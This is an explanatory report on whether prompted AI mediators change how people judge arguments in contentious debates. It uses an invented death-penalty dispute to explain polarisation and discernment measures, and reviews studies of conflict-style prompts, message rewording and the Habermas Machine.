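# AI mediators in contentious debates: do prompted dialogue strategies change how people judge arguments?

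## What an AI mediator is and what counts as judging an argument

An AI mediator is a language model that enters a dispute between people as a third party, to help them or their audience deal with the disagreement. A developer can turn an ordinary chatbot into one with a short prompt telling it to concede points, propose a compromise, restate each side or ask questions. Researchers have tried such systems on disputes over politics, religion and refunds. Some want to make conversations calmer, while others want to help participants and readers better tell a dispute's good arguments from its bad ones, which is harder to measure.

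### Four roles in one dispute

In an invented comment thread under a news story about capital punishment, Dana writes that the death penalty prevents murders and cites a study in which murder rates fell after states adopted it. Luis answers with a study of neighbouring states, where those without the death penalty had fewer murders, and adds that only a sadist could believe Dana's figures. Dana calls him a friend of murderers. Several hundred people read the exchange without commenting.

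A moderator deals with insults by removing, flagging or limiting what people post. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI describes a bot for online group discussions that scores each speaker's words for toxicity. When a score passes a threshold, the bot polls the listeners, and if most of them find the speaker offensive, it cuts the speaker off for a few minutes. The bot does not consider the substance of the debate, such as whether the death penalty deters crime.

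A mediator replies to the dispute. It might point out that Dana's study compares years while Luis's compares places, and ask each of them what finding would change their mind. Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025), in *From Moderation to Mediation*, divide this work into "judgment", in which the model identifies unfair claims, emotional triggers and points of escalation, and "steering", in which it writes a message to calm things down. They report that such messages made Reddit flame wars less toxic, but a language model simulated the users who responded. "Steering" can also mean that the mediator shifts people's conclusions in a particular direction, whether or not anyone intended it. This sense is less comfortable, and it matters more for judging arguments.

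A persuader argues for a conclusion chosen in advance. If its operator wants less support for the death penalty, it tries to change Dana's mind but not Luis's, and it may be just as courteous as a mediator. A debate opponent has no fixed side, so it puts Luis's case to Dana and Dana's case to Luis. Hruschka and Appel, in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, built bots of this kind for two experiments with 1,035 US adults. Most participants wrote down their opinion on the political issue where they held their most extreme view, and a chatbot then argued against that opinion.

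These labels describe what a system's operator wants it to do, which may differ from what it does. A mediator that summarises Dana's position in one weak sentence and Luis's in three good ones is persuading, whatever its instructions.

### Who hears the mediator

A mediator can address Dana and Luis, the silent readers, or one person in private, and each choice makes for a different experiment.

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes (2026)* concerns mediators who address the disputants. Two people played a buyer and a seller arguing over a basketball jersey. The buyer believed the wrong jersey had arrived and wanted a refund, while the seller said the buyer had misread the listing. The mediator, a person or a model, could see what each party had said they wanted, and decided whether to step in and what to say. The mediator in *AI can help humans find common ground in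 democratic deliberation* (2024) addressed a whole group. It used participants' written opinions to draft a statement of common ground, then revised the draft based on their critiques.

When people read a debate without taking part, researchers can keep the thread fixed and change only the mediator's replies, as they did when they tested five conflict styles on an audience. This makes it easier to attribute differences in the readers' judgments to the replies. But these readers haven't insulted anyone and have no statements of their own to retract, so they may respond to a mediator differently from people in the debate.

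Hruschka and Appel's participants talked to the chatbot alone, with no one from the other side present, so the model had to supply both the opposing case and a way of presenting it. Duke Today's *Bridging Political Divides With Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes another private arrangement, in which a chatbot rewords one person's question about gun control to make it more constructive for the recipient. *LLMediator* (2023) presents a single prototype for settling disputes online that can suggest a milder version of a party's angry message, draft a message for a human mediator, or potentially post in the conversation on its own.

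Findings do not carry over easily between these settings. If a reworded message leads Luis to apologise, that does not show whether a reader of the thread can now see the weakness in his study. The statistics also differ. Dana and Luis affect each other's answers, so researchers cannot count them as two independent observations, but they can count a thousand people who separately read the same fixed thread as a thousand.

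### System prompts and the two meanings of prompt tuning

A chatbot usually gets one of these roles from a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation and that users normally never see. The prompt does not change the model itself. A prompted strategy is a way of conducting dialogue that comes from such instructions alone.

Hruschka and Appel gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, detailed instructions for conversational receptiveness, which is wording that signals openness to the other side, such as hedging, acknowledging the other person's point and avoiding flat denial. The prompts for receptive bots specified kinds of phrase to use and to avoid, and an unreceptive bot got the reverse instructions. A further version also had to end every message with active listening, such as paraphrasing or asking questions. On a software measure of receptiveness,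 the receptive bots scored between 2.4 and 4.1 standard deviations above the unreceptive and control bots, a very large difference by the standards of psychology. Written instructions can therefore change a chatbot's manner a great deal, but they may also change its arguments, since a bot told to hedge may choose milder ones.

People sometimes call a mediator of this kind "prompt-tuned", meaning that somebody wrote its instructions by hand, read what the model produced, and revised the wording until the model behaved as intended. This report uses the term in that sense, but in machine learning it also refers to a technique that adjusts numbers instead of wording. A language model converts text into lists of numbers, called vectors, before processing it. In the machine-learning technique, engineers put extra vectors in front of the user's text, and a training algorithm adjusts them over many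 examples until the model's output improves on some score. The model's own parameters don't change. The resulting vectors need not correspond to any words, so nobody can read them as an instruction, whereas a critic can read a hand-written prompt, delete the sentence about conceding points, and run the experiment again.

Some AI mediators are trained for the task. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* tested one of these, so its results do not show what written instructions alone could achieve.

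### The measures

Issue polarisation is how extreme people's positions on a question are. Hruschka and Appel measured it as the distance from the middle of an 11-point scale that ran from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. On such a scale numbered from 0 to 10, Dana, who stands at 9 in favour of the death penalty, scores |9 − 5| = 4. Her score drops to 2 if she moves to 7, but stays at 4 if she moves to 1, even though she has changed sides. Because the measure doesn't record which side someone is on, researchers also need the raw positions to detect steering.

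In their first experiment, the average across all groups fell from 4.09 before the chat to 3.54 after it. Part of this fall may have nothing to do with the chat, because the researchers had picked the issue on which each person's answer was most extreme, and extreme answers tend to drift back towards the middle when someone answers the same question again. The experiment therefore needed a control group, which chatted with the bot about firefighters.

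Affective polarisation is how much more coldly people feel towards those who disagree with them than towards those who agree. Researchers often measure it with a feeling thermometer, a slider from 0 (extremely cold) to 100 (extremely warm). If Dana supports the death penalty and rates fellow supporters 75 and opponents 30, the gap is 45. Hruschka and Appel recorded only the rating for a person who disagrees, which rose from 36.5 to 38.4 in the first experiment. That rating alone can't show whether people warmed only to opponents or to everyone.

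Perceived argument strength is a survey score for how convincing, believable and important a person finds an argument. A typical item would be "This argument is convincing", with answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Someone who answers 4 for convincing, 5 for believable and 3 for important gives the argument an average score of 4. In *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments*, Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025) used a single rating from 1 (extremely bad) to 6 (extremely good). They told participants to base it on how well the evidence supported the conclusion.

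Discernment is the gap between how people rate strong arguments and how they rate weak ones, whichever side the arguments favour. Suppose Dana rates four arguments on the six-point scale, before and after meeting one of three imaginary mediators:

| Dana's ratings | Strong, her side | Strong, other side | Weak, her side | Weak, other side | Average | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3.75 | 1.5 |
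| After a mediator that praises everything | 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.75 | 1.5 |
| After a mediator that urges respect for the other side | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| After a mediator that helps her check the evidence | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3.75 | 2.5 |

Praise raises perceived argument strength by one point but doesn't improve discernment. The appeal for respect ends Dana's favouritism, since her ratings for both sides now average 4.5, but her discernment falls because she rates the other side's weak argument higher as well as its strong one. Only the last mediator improves her judgement, and it does so without changing her average rating.

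Calculating discernment requires deciding beforehand which arguments are strong. Deans-Browne and colleagues took their good arguments from an educational website that sets out both sides of public controversies. Their weak arguments contradicted themselves by opening with evidence for the conclusion, turning to evidence against it, and then switching back. Every argument was 75 words long. The 112 participants rated the good arguments 0.68 points higher on average, which is effectively a discernment score. *Ambivalent Stereotypes and Persuasion* uses a similar index for a review of a shower foam. A pilot study had sorted the review's claims by strength, and the researchers subtracted each person's ratings of the weak claims from their ratings of the strong ones to estimate how systematically that person had processed the text. How far such ratings capture good judgement is disputed.

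### Biased assimilation

Dana and Luis will probably each think the study they cited is the better one. People rate arguments and evidence for their own side as stronger, which psychologists call biased assimilation. *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) is the classic demonstration, and it used the same dispute.

The researchers chose 48 students with firm views on capital punishment, half for and half against, from a class survey of 151 Stanford undergraduates. Every student read about two fabricated studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it does not. For each study, the student saw a card with the result, then a second card with the method and some criticisms of it, and then rated from −8 to 8 how well the study was done and how convincing it was.

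Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, report how convincing students in Lord and colleagues' experiment found two studies on the death penalty. Supporters of the death penalty rated the pro-deterrence study 1.4 and the other study −1.8, while opponents rated them −2.1 and 0.1. Over the whole session, supporters reported becoming 1.5 points more favourable to the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points less favourable. Lord and colleagues concluded that mixed evidence pushes the two camps further apart.

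But after seeing only the result card, both camps reported moving toward whichever study they had just read. They diverged once they had read the method and the criticisms. This fits the finding in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) that people spend longer examining an argument against their beliefs, try harder to refute it, and judge it weaker.

The 1979 finding that people rate a study as more convincing when it agrees with their view has held up in later work. When Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure online with 118 people, supporters found the congenial study more convincing by 4.1 points and opponents by 2.2, compared with 3.2 and 2.2 at Stanford. The claim that the two sides move further apart after reading mixed evidence has held up poorly. Every student in 1979 read the same mixed evidence, so there was no comparison group, and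 the students themselves reported how much they thought their views had changed.

Guess and Coppock therefore also randomly assigned people to different mixtures of studies and compared their positions on a seven-point scale. According to the corrected figures in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, replacing two studies against deterrence with two in favour moved supporters of the death penalty an estimated 0.68 points towards it. Opponents moved an estimated 0.23 points towards it, but the effects behind that figure are too small to distinguish from zero. Further experiments on gun control and the minimum wage showed no sign of backlash either. Guess and Coppock acknowledge that averages could hide a few people who move away from the evidence, and *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (Kuhn and Lao, 1996) had already described polarisation from mixed evidence as real but infrequent. So Dana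 can think poorly of Luis's study and still shift slightly towards its conclusion.

A lopsided rating isn't always a mistake, either. If Dana has read ten sound studies that found deterrence, she has reason to doubt an eleventh that did not. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, point out that rational learning and motivated learning often look alike to an observer. The ratings do show how much weight prior belief carries. In the experiment by Deans-Browne and colleagues, each step up a seven-point belief scale added 0.20 to an argument's rating. The difference between the two ends of the scale was therefore 1.2 points, nearly twice the 0.68-point gap between good arguments and self-contradictory ones.

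*Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts (2025)* suggests that evidence is less likely to change partisans' minds when the setting is hostile, so a mediator may have room to help.

### Liking, changing one's mind and judging better

Studies of AI mediators report several kinds of success that are easy to confuse. One is that people like the conversation. Hruschka and Appel, for example, asked participants how willing they would be to talk to the same AI again. Another is that people rate the mediator's statements highly. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. A third is that people change their minds. The same study reports that participants often updated their views afterwards and converged on a shared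 position.

Neither result establishes that anyone judged the arguments better. Dana might enjoy talking to a mediator that flatters her. She might give up the death penalty because a courteous mediator put a bad argument to her well, or because it left out the best evidence on her side, and a whole group can converge on an error in the same way. Her judgement of the evidence can also improve without either result. She may come to see that her study is weak and that Luis's is no better, but still support the death penalty because she thinks murderers deserve it. She would then show no change on a scale of issue polarisation, and might well say that she had not enjoyed the conversation. An experiment can detect this improvement only if it includes strong and weak arguments for both sides, with their quality settled in advance, and compares the gap between people's ratings of the strong and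 weak arguments with and without the mediator.

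## Five conflict styles written as prompts and tested on readers

In *AI-Driven Mediation Strategies for Audience Depolarisation in Online Debates*, Govers, Velloso, Kostakos and Goncalves (2024) tested whether a mediator's way of handling conflict affects people who read a debate without joining it. They argue that moderation is not enough because it doesn't address the disagreement behind a post, whereas a mediator can offer questions and ideas that take the discussion further. They wanted readers to hold less extreme opinions and to see the debaters as less far apart.

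### Two axes and five styles

The styles come from the Thomas-Kilmann Conflict Mode Instrument, a questionnaire that Kenneth Thomas and Ralph Kilmann published in 1974 to show people how they tend to behave in a conflict. It describes behaviour on two axes. Assertiveness is how hard someone pushes their own concerns, and cooperativeness is how far they try to meet the other person's.

Suppose two colleagues want the same week off. One who insists on having it is competing, which is assertive and uncooperative. One who gives it up is accommodating, which is cooperative and unassertive. Saying nothing and hoping the clash goes away is avoiding, which is low in both assertiveness and cooperativeness. If the colleagues take half the week each, they are compromising, which is in the middle on both. If they ask each other why they want that week, they might learn that one is going camping from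 Monday to Thursday and the other only needs Friday, for a wedding. Working out that both can have everything they wanted is collaborating, which is high on both.

The five-style model was made for people with something at stake. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) applies it that way, assigning the styles to language models that played the disputants and not to the mediator. In one set-up, disputants with the collaborating style reached a successful outcome 93% of the time.

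A mediator has no holiday of its own at stake, so the axes need to be redefined. Cooperativeness can mean how far the mediator addresses each debater's grievances, and assertiveness can mean how hard it presses its own view or solution. The accommodating style is the hardest to translate. One colleague can give way to the other, but a mediator that gives way to both Dana and Luis endorses contradictory claims, and if it gives way to only one, it takes a side.

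Professional mediators classify their methods differently from the Thomas-Kilmann styles. The prompt in *ProMediate* (2025), a test of AI agents in negotiations with several parties, describes four approaches. A facilitative mediator asks open questions and offers no solutions, a transformative mediator tries to improve how the parties treat each other, and a problem-solving mediator works towards a settlement. An evaluative mediator gives opinions on the issues and may point out weaknesses. Of the four approaches, this one comes closest to helping a reader judge an argument, and none of the Thomas-Kilmann styles requires it.

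### From a style to an instruction

The prompt for a conflict style can be very short. In *From Divergence to Consensus*, Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles (2025) wrote five single-sentence moves for a model that helps groups agree. The one for compromise begins "Suggest potential compromises".

The instructions and replies below are invented examples of the five styles, not the wording Govers and colleagues used. Each reply responds to Dana and Luis's quarrel over their two death penalty studies.

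| Style | Instruction to the model | Reply to Dana and Luis |
|---|---|---|
| Competing | Decide which view is best supported and press it. Do not concede points. | "Neither study shows what you say it shows. Murder rates change over time for many reasons, and neighbouring states differ in many ways. You should both stop citing them." |
| Collaborating | Find out what each person cares about most, and look for a way forward that serves both. | "Dana wants fewer murders, and Luis doesn't want the state to kill people for no benefit. Both of you need to know whether executions deter. Would you both trust a study that followed neighbouring states before and after one of them changed its law?" |
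| Compromising | Propose a middle position in which each side gives something up. | "Could you meet halfway? Dana could accept limiting executions to the very worst murders, and Luis could accept keeping them legal for those." |
| Avoiding | Do not engage with the disagreement. Calm things down, or suggest leaving it for later. | "This is a painful subject, and nobody will settle it tonight. It may be best to leave it for now." |
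| Accommodating | Acknowledge each side's concerns and concede what you can. Do not press a view of your own. | "Dana, a fall in murders is a good reason to think the penalty protects people. Luis, you're right that the states without it had fewer murders, and it's fair to worry about killing people for nothing." |

These replies differ greatly in content as well as tone. The competing reply names flaws in the two studies and the collaborating reply describes a better design, so both help a reader weigh the evidence. The compromising reply ignores the evidence and proposes a policy. The accommodating reply is the kindest, but it presents two weak studies as good reasons. If readers respond differently to the five styles, the content of the replies may therefore be as much the cause as their manner. Hruschka and Appel's receptive and unreceptive prompts come closer to varying only the manner.

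*CC-Mediation* (2026), which evaluates models as mediators between people from different cultures, includes an exchange that resembles the collaborating style. Two speakers, Ryan and Mia, are stuck on whether heavy drinkers make good neighbours for a friend who is moving house. The mediator says that both clearly want the best for the friend, and asks what makes a good neighbour. The conversation improves, and Ryan and Mia agree that a friendly atmosphere matters. However, Ryan still thinks that drinking brings neighbours together, and Mia still wants neighbours who don't disturb the peace.

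### What the readers reported

Shahid, Dittgen and colleagues (2024) report in *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online* that Govers and colleagues had Americans review polarising threads with comments from both human and model mediators. A comparison condition had no mediator. The study measured readers' own opinions, perceived argument strength and a "Perceived Consensus Score", which Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles describe as a rating of how realistic people think an agreement is.

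The highly cooperative styles scored higher on perceived argument strength. Govers and colleagues take this to mean that cooperative mediators make more persuasive arguments. The score therefore measures how convincing the mediator was rather than how discerning readers were. A reader could give the mediator the highest score without noticing anything wrong with Dana's study or Luis's.

Readers who saw the accommodating mediator were about three times as likely to become less polarised as those who saw no mediator. The compromising style and the forceful style, which corresponds to competing, both did poorly on this measure. But readers who saw the compromising mediator were 22.2% more likely than those who saw no mediator to believe the debaters could reach a consensus.

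Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles summarise the study as showing that highly cooperative strategies were best both at depolarising and at making consensus seem achievable. This obscures an odd result for compromise, which changed how readers saw the debaters but had little effect on readers' own opinions. One possible explanation is that a proposed deal, such as limiting executions to the worst murders, shows readers how Dana and Luis might settle but gives them no reason to think differently about the death penalty. The accommodating mediator does give them a reason, by telling supporters of the death penalty that Luis has a point and opponents that Dana has one.

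If that is how accommodation works, it may not improve judgement. Depolarisation means a move towards the middle of the scale, which is right only when the evidence is balanced. A mediator that concedes something to everyone would move readers towards the middle just as effectively if one side had ten good studies and the other had none. Hearing that the other side has a point can correct readers who dismissed it unfairly, but it can also mislead readers who dismissed it for good reason, and we cannot tell from Govers and colleagues' result which of these happened.

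### Three times the odds or three times the probability

"Three times as likely" can mean three times the probability or three times the odds. The probability is the number of readers who depolarise divided by the number of all readers, and the odds are the same number divided by the number who do not. If 20 readers in 100 depolarise without a mediator, the probability is 0.20 and the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Tripling the probability gives 60 readers in 100, but tripling the odds to 0.75 gives only about 43. In general, if a share *p* of readers depolarise without a mediator, tripling the odds raises that share to 3*p* / (1 + 2*p*).

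| Readers who depolarise with no mediator | If the probability triples | If the odds triple |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 25% |
| 20% | 60% | 43% |
| 30% | 90% | 56% |
| 40% | impossible (120%) | 67% |

The two readings give similar results when few people depolarise on their own, but the gap widens as that share rises. The share may well be high in an experiment like this one, because extreme answers tend to drift back towards the middle. If it were 30%, the accommodating mediator would depolarise an extra 60 readers in 100 on one reading and an extra 26 on the other.

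Tripled odds are the safer reading, although the phrase alone does not settle the matter. Researchers usually analyse a yes-or-no outcome with logistic regression, which produces odds ratios, and they often describe those ratios as "times more likely". Shahid and colleagues, for example, asked people and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to choose the more constructive of two comments, one built on facts and logic and the other on balancing opposing views. They report that GPT-4 was 2.46 times more likely than people to choose the balanced comment. This figure makes sense only as an odds ratio, because people preferred the balanced comments too. They must have chosen them more than half the time, and 2.46 times anything above 50% is more than 100%.

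The 22.2% figure has the same problem. If 40% of readers thought a consensus was possible without a mediator, a 22.2% increase in the probability would bring the share to 49%. An increase of 22.2 percentage points would bring it to 62%, and a 22.2% increase in the odds would bring it to only 45%. Under the first and third interpretations, the compromising mediator would have changed the minds of fewer than one reader in ten.

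### Staged threads and guesses about debaters

The experiment's main weakness is that nobody in the threads could answer the mediator. Readers who said the debaters could agree were predicting the behaviour of people who would never see the proposal. A real Luis might accept it, ignore it, or call the mediator a friend of murderers too. This is less of a problem for the results on readers' own opinions, because those readers did see the mediator's replies. But on a real platform the debaters would respond, and an accommodating comment may affect readers differently when three more insults follow it than when it ends the thread.

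Studies with real participants suggest that readers' forecasts may be too hopeful. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) reports that only 12% of people who had posted toxic comments responded when invited to talk with a chatbot. Of the resulting conversations, 21% included some hostility, and 21% of participants reflected on their own behaviour to some degree. The bot's approach made a large difference, as Govers and colleagues would expect. Depending on the approach, hostility was as low as 11% and reflection as high as 38%.

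*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* tested mediators in a role-played refund dispute, where participants could respond to the mediator's messages. The human participants all played the seller and learned only afterwards that the buyer was GPT-4o. Sellers expressed less negative emotion after the AI mediator's messages than before them, with the average score falling from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Human mediators, who were novices recruited online, produced no significant fall. The AI mediator did not clearly help sellers reach a settlement. Someone walked away in 47% of disputes with an AI mediator, compared with 54% without a mediator and 58% with a human one, and differences of that size could easily be chance. The emotion scores came from GPT-4.1, which agreed moderately with human raters about anger and hardly at all about fear.

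The ranking of the five styles also needs repeating because it comes from one generation of models. Govers and colleagues presented their paper in May 2024, so the model behind their mediators is more than two and a half years old, and much stronger ones have replaced it. A current model might follow the accommodating instruction more faithfully, or find a compromise that readers take seriously. It might also argue so well in every style that the differences between the styles shrink. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) tested a related idea and found a narrower effect. People argued a political position with an AI partner, and a cooperative discussion improved their feelings towards the other side more than a debate did, but only if they were arguing against their own view. Even then the advantage was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation.

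### Whether models can carry out the role

Comparing styles makes sense only if the model can understand a dispute and write a suitable reply. Li and colleagues split mediation into judging a conversation and steering it, and tested both on real arguments from Reddit. They collected 1,834 posts from forums on subjects such as religion, sport and gaming, and had Gemini 2.5 score how likely each was to contain a flame war. After filtering, 737 posts remained, each with the replies surrounding its two most hostile users.

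Twelve models then analysed the threads and wrote messages to calm them. To grade this work, the researchers had three leading models propose principles of good mediation for each conversation. Another model merged the lists, and three trained people checked them. A further model scored each mediator from 1 to 10 against the final list. The averages ranged from 7.81 for a small version of Llama to 8.41 for two versions of Claude 4.5. Models that judged the threads well also tended to steer them well. Religion was among the hardest topics, with a best steering score of 8.13, compared with 8.76 for lifestyle.

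High scores from a model are weaker evidence than they seem. The scorer appears to have been Llama-3-8B, which is far less capable than most of the commercial models it was grading, and its scores for all twelve fell within 0.6 points of each other. When Shahid and colleagues asked for reasons, GPT-4 stressed politeness and the inclusion of contrasting views, while people gave more weight to logic and facts than GPT-4 did. A model that grades mediators may therefore favour courteous and balanced ones even when they do little to clarify the argument.

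Li and colleagues tested the messages on simulated users, whose replies then contained fewer toxic words and exclamation marks but were almost as argumentative as before. If real people responded the same way, mediation would make them more polite without making them much less argumentative. The researchers then compared the models' messages with ones that trained people had written for an earlier collection of conflicts. The models' messages were longer and much less readable, asked fewer questions and addressed people as "you" less often. Some of these differences may come from the disputes, since the human mediators had dealt with different threads.

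Tan, Westermann and colleagues (2024) made a more direct comparison in *Robots in the Middle* by having a person and GPT-4o mediate the same disputes. The researchers invented 50 four-message disputes about things like barking dogs, undelivered parcels and a laptop repair. For each dispute, each mediator chose up to three of the 13 kinds of intervention listed in a Canadian government guide, such as encouraging the parties to exchange information or suggesting a break. Both mediators then wrote a message carrying out the person's choices, so that evaluators could compare the wording separately from the choice of interventions. The evaluators did not know which version came from the model.

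Evaluators preferred the model's choice of intervention in 22 disputes and the person's in 19, and saw no difference in 9. Counting ties, the paper reports that the model's choice was as good or better in 62% of cases. By the same count, the person's choice was as good or better in 56%, so the two were about level. The model had a much clearer advantage in writing the messages. Evaluators preferred its message in 60% of disputes and rated it at least equal in 84%.

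In one of the 50 disputes, someone asks another person to delete a photo of them from social media, and the other person refuses and mocks them. The human mediator wrote that the photo must come down because keeping it online without consent is illegal. The evaluator preferred GPT-4o's message, which suggested replacing the photo with one that both of them found funny. Tan and colleagues report that human-written messages often lost marks for proposing very specific solutions or saying who was at fault, which may not be a mediator's place. That standard is reasonable for two people who need to settle a quarrel, but a bystander trying to work out who was right would have learned more from the human's message, provided that its statement of the law was correct.

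The human comparison was also weak. Co-authors of the paper wrote the human messages, and neither they nor the evaluators had training in mediation or spoke English as a first language. Fluent wording may have counted for more than it would with professional mediators. The disputes also stopped at the mediator's message, so the study shows which message evaluators preferred but not which would have worked.

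A model can also write a good message without keeping to its assigned style. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, the mediator's instructions were to let the parties resolve the dispute themselves if possible, and to step in for reasons such as personal attacks, deadlock or misunderstanding. The AI mediator, based on GPT-5, was also told to be neutral and to guide the parties to a voluntary agreement. It suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for human mediators who had read nearly the same text. In one message, it offered a choice of two complete packages covering the refund, the apology and the reviews. The researchers suggest that language models may lean towards evaluative mediation, in which the mediator proposes solutions, without being asked to. This can help both sides in a refund dispute, where they have several things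 to exchange. Dana and Luis have much less to trade, and a model with the same tendency might offer them a compromise even when its prompt called for another style.

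## The case that respectful mediation helps people weigh opposing views

Many researchers who build AI mediators think people often dismiss an argument because they feel that the person making it has attacked them or hasn't listened to them. These researchers hope a mediator can restore respect and so let people consider the argument, whether or not they change sides. Dana, for example, might have looked more carefully at Luis's study if he had left out the remark about sadists.

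In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) cite research linking the feeling of being understood to better relations between people who disagree. They expect this feeling to strengthen "democratic reciprocity", which means granting opponents the same right to express and promote their views that one wants for oneself. Reciprocity doesn't require agreement, but in its strongest form it includes being open to persuasion.

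A respectful mediator can improve judgement only if its wording makes people feel heard, feeling heard makes them more open to opponents, and that openness changes how they weigh arguments. Experiments have produced far more evidence about the first two steps than about the third. For instance, the accommodating mediator succeeded with readers, but that does not show whether they judged the debaters' arguments any better.

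### Rewording messages about gun control

In October 2022, Argyle and colleagues asked 1,574 people in the United States for their views on gun laws. They paired people who wanted stricter laws with people who did not, and had each pair discuss the subject in an online chat. In some randomly chosen pairs, one person had an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model.

The assistant intercepted that person's first message of more than four words, and then a message at every other turn, whatever the messages said. Each time, it offered three rewordings in random order. One restated the partner's main point to show that the sender had understood it. Another validated the partner's right to a different opinion, with a phrase such as "I can see you care a lot about this issue". The third made the message more polite. The sender could choose a rewording, edit it, or send the original.

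Suppose Luis had such an assistant when he typed that only a sadist could believe Dana's figures. The restatement might begin "You're saying that murders fell after states adopted the death penalty", and the validation might begin "I can see that preventing murders matters to you". The polite version might be "I don't find those figures convincing". Luis still disagrees with Dana in all three versions, but none explains what is wrong with her study, because his original message didn't.

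Argyle and colleagues report that people accepted 1,798 of 2,742 suggested rewordings, or about two-thirds. Politeness accounted for 40% of those accepted, and restatement and validation for 30% each. However, their analysis of the wording covers 899 original messages that people replaced, exactly half of 1,798. They do not explain the difference, so the true acceptance rate is uncertain.

The reworded messages contained more hedging, acknowledgement and agreement than the originals. The mix of topics, as classified by software, was the same before and after rewording. A message about background checks therefore stayed on that topic, but its argument may have become weaker or stronger.

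After the chat, participants answered five questions about whether they had felt understood and respected. Four more questions measured reciprocity, or attitudes toward opponents in general, with statements such as "I respect the opinions of people who disagree with me on gun regulation". When the assistant had made at least one suggestion to a participant, that person's partner rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher than people in unassisted chats did, and scored 2.5 points higher on reciprocity. In chats long enough for four suggestions, the gain in reciprocity was about 6 points.

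The senders did not rate the conversation any higher, which makes sense because nobody was rewording messages for their benefit. Yet their reciprocity rose about as much as their partners' did, which feeling heard cannot easily explain. Perhaps choosing a respectful message makes the sender more open too, but Argyle and colleagues say their experiment could not explore why senders and partners differed.

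These gains were modest, and the researchers found no remaining effect when they contacted participants again nearly three months later. Only 44% of participants were in chats that ran to the intended length, so the 6-point figure depends on the assumption that the suggestions did not influence who stayed. The researchers' own checks supported that assumption.

Opinions on gun policy shifted slightly in all the conversations, but no more in those with the assistant. Argyle and colleagues count this as a success, since they wanted to improve conversations without pushing anyone towards a position. But the result could also mean that partners found the sender nicer and gave the sender's arguments no more weight. Nobody in the experiment rated any arguments, so we can't tell whether that happened.

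A mediator also has less to offer people who already feel heard. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three working on a charity allocation task gave average ratings for feeling heard of 4.4 with an AI facilitator and 4.5 without one. Calming people down doesn't reliably produce the expected benefits either. The AI mediator in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* calmed disputants more than human novices did, but the evidence that it led them to deals better for both sides was only marginally significant.

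### How the Habermas Machine finds a group statement

The rewording assistant softens what two people say to each other. The mediator in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* instead communicates with each participant privately, like a human mediator who visits the parties in separate rooms. Its developers, most of them at Google DeepMind, named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who proposed that rational people would agree if they could deliberate under ideal conditions.

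A group of about five people receives a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member spends five minutes writing an opinion and the reasons for it. A language model then drafts many candidate statements that might express the group's common ground. A second model, the personalised reward model, reads each member's opinion and predicts how that member would rank the candidates. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) calls this process a simulated election and reports that it contributed more than any other part of the system to statements that groups endorsed.

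For example, a group of five might have three candidate statements. The first supports voting at 16, the second supports it only for local elections, and the third would keep the age at 18. The model predicts that two members prefer them in that order, two prefer the reverse order, and the fifth likes the local option best. In a head-to-head vote, the local option beats each alternative three to two, so it wins even though only one member puts it first.

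The Schulze method, which Tessler and colleagues give as an example of a suitable rule, always picks the candidate that beats every other one head to head, if there is one. This helps compromises when opinion is divided as above. But if three of the five members rank voting at 16 first, it wins however much the other two dislike it. The rule therefore gives a minority little protection, so the minority has to rely on how the model drafts the candidates and on the next stage, in which members criticise the result.

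The real members rank several of the machine's statements, and each member privately writes a critique of the winner. The machine uses these critiques, along with the original opinions and the first winner, to draft new statements and run the simulated election again. The members rank the new statements, then choose between the original winner and the revised one. The round takes about 15 minutes.

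### Agreement, persuasion and minority views

The researchers compared the machine with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and randomly choosing one member of each group to mediate. These mediators received training, and a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the person's 44%. Participants tended to favour longer statements, and the machine's averaged 126 words against 105, but they still endorsed its statements more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The human mediators were not professionals, and their groups had no chance to critique their drafts.

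In three sets of groups, members preferred the statement revised in light of their critiques to the original between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have valued a statement more just because they had worked on it, so the researchers ran another 50 groups in which everyone wrote critiques, but some of the new statements came from a version of the machine that was not given the critiques. Groups ranked the statements that drew on their critiques above those that did not. This is good evidence that people find a statement more acceptable when it responds to their objections.

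The researchers also measured whether groups became less divided. They scored each group by the gap between the percentages of its members on each side of a question, so a group of five that splits three to two scores 20, and one that splits four to one scores 60. After deliberation the average score rose by about eight points. If every member takes a side, that amounts to one person in 25 joining their group's majority. In one set of groups, the share in complete agreement rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Participants reported no change of view in 60% of rounds and a move towards the group's opinion in 30%.

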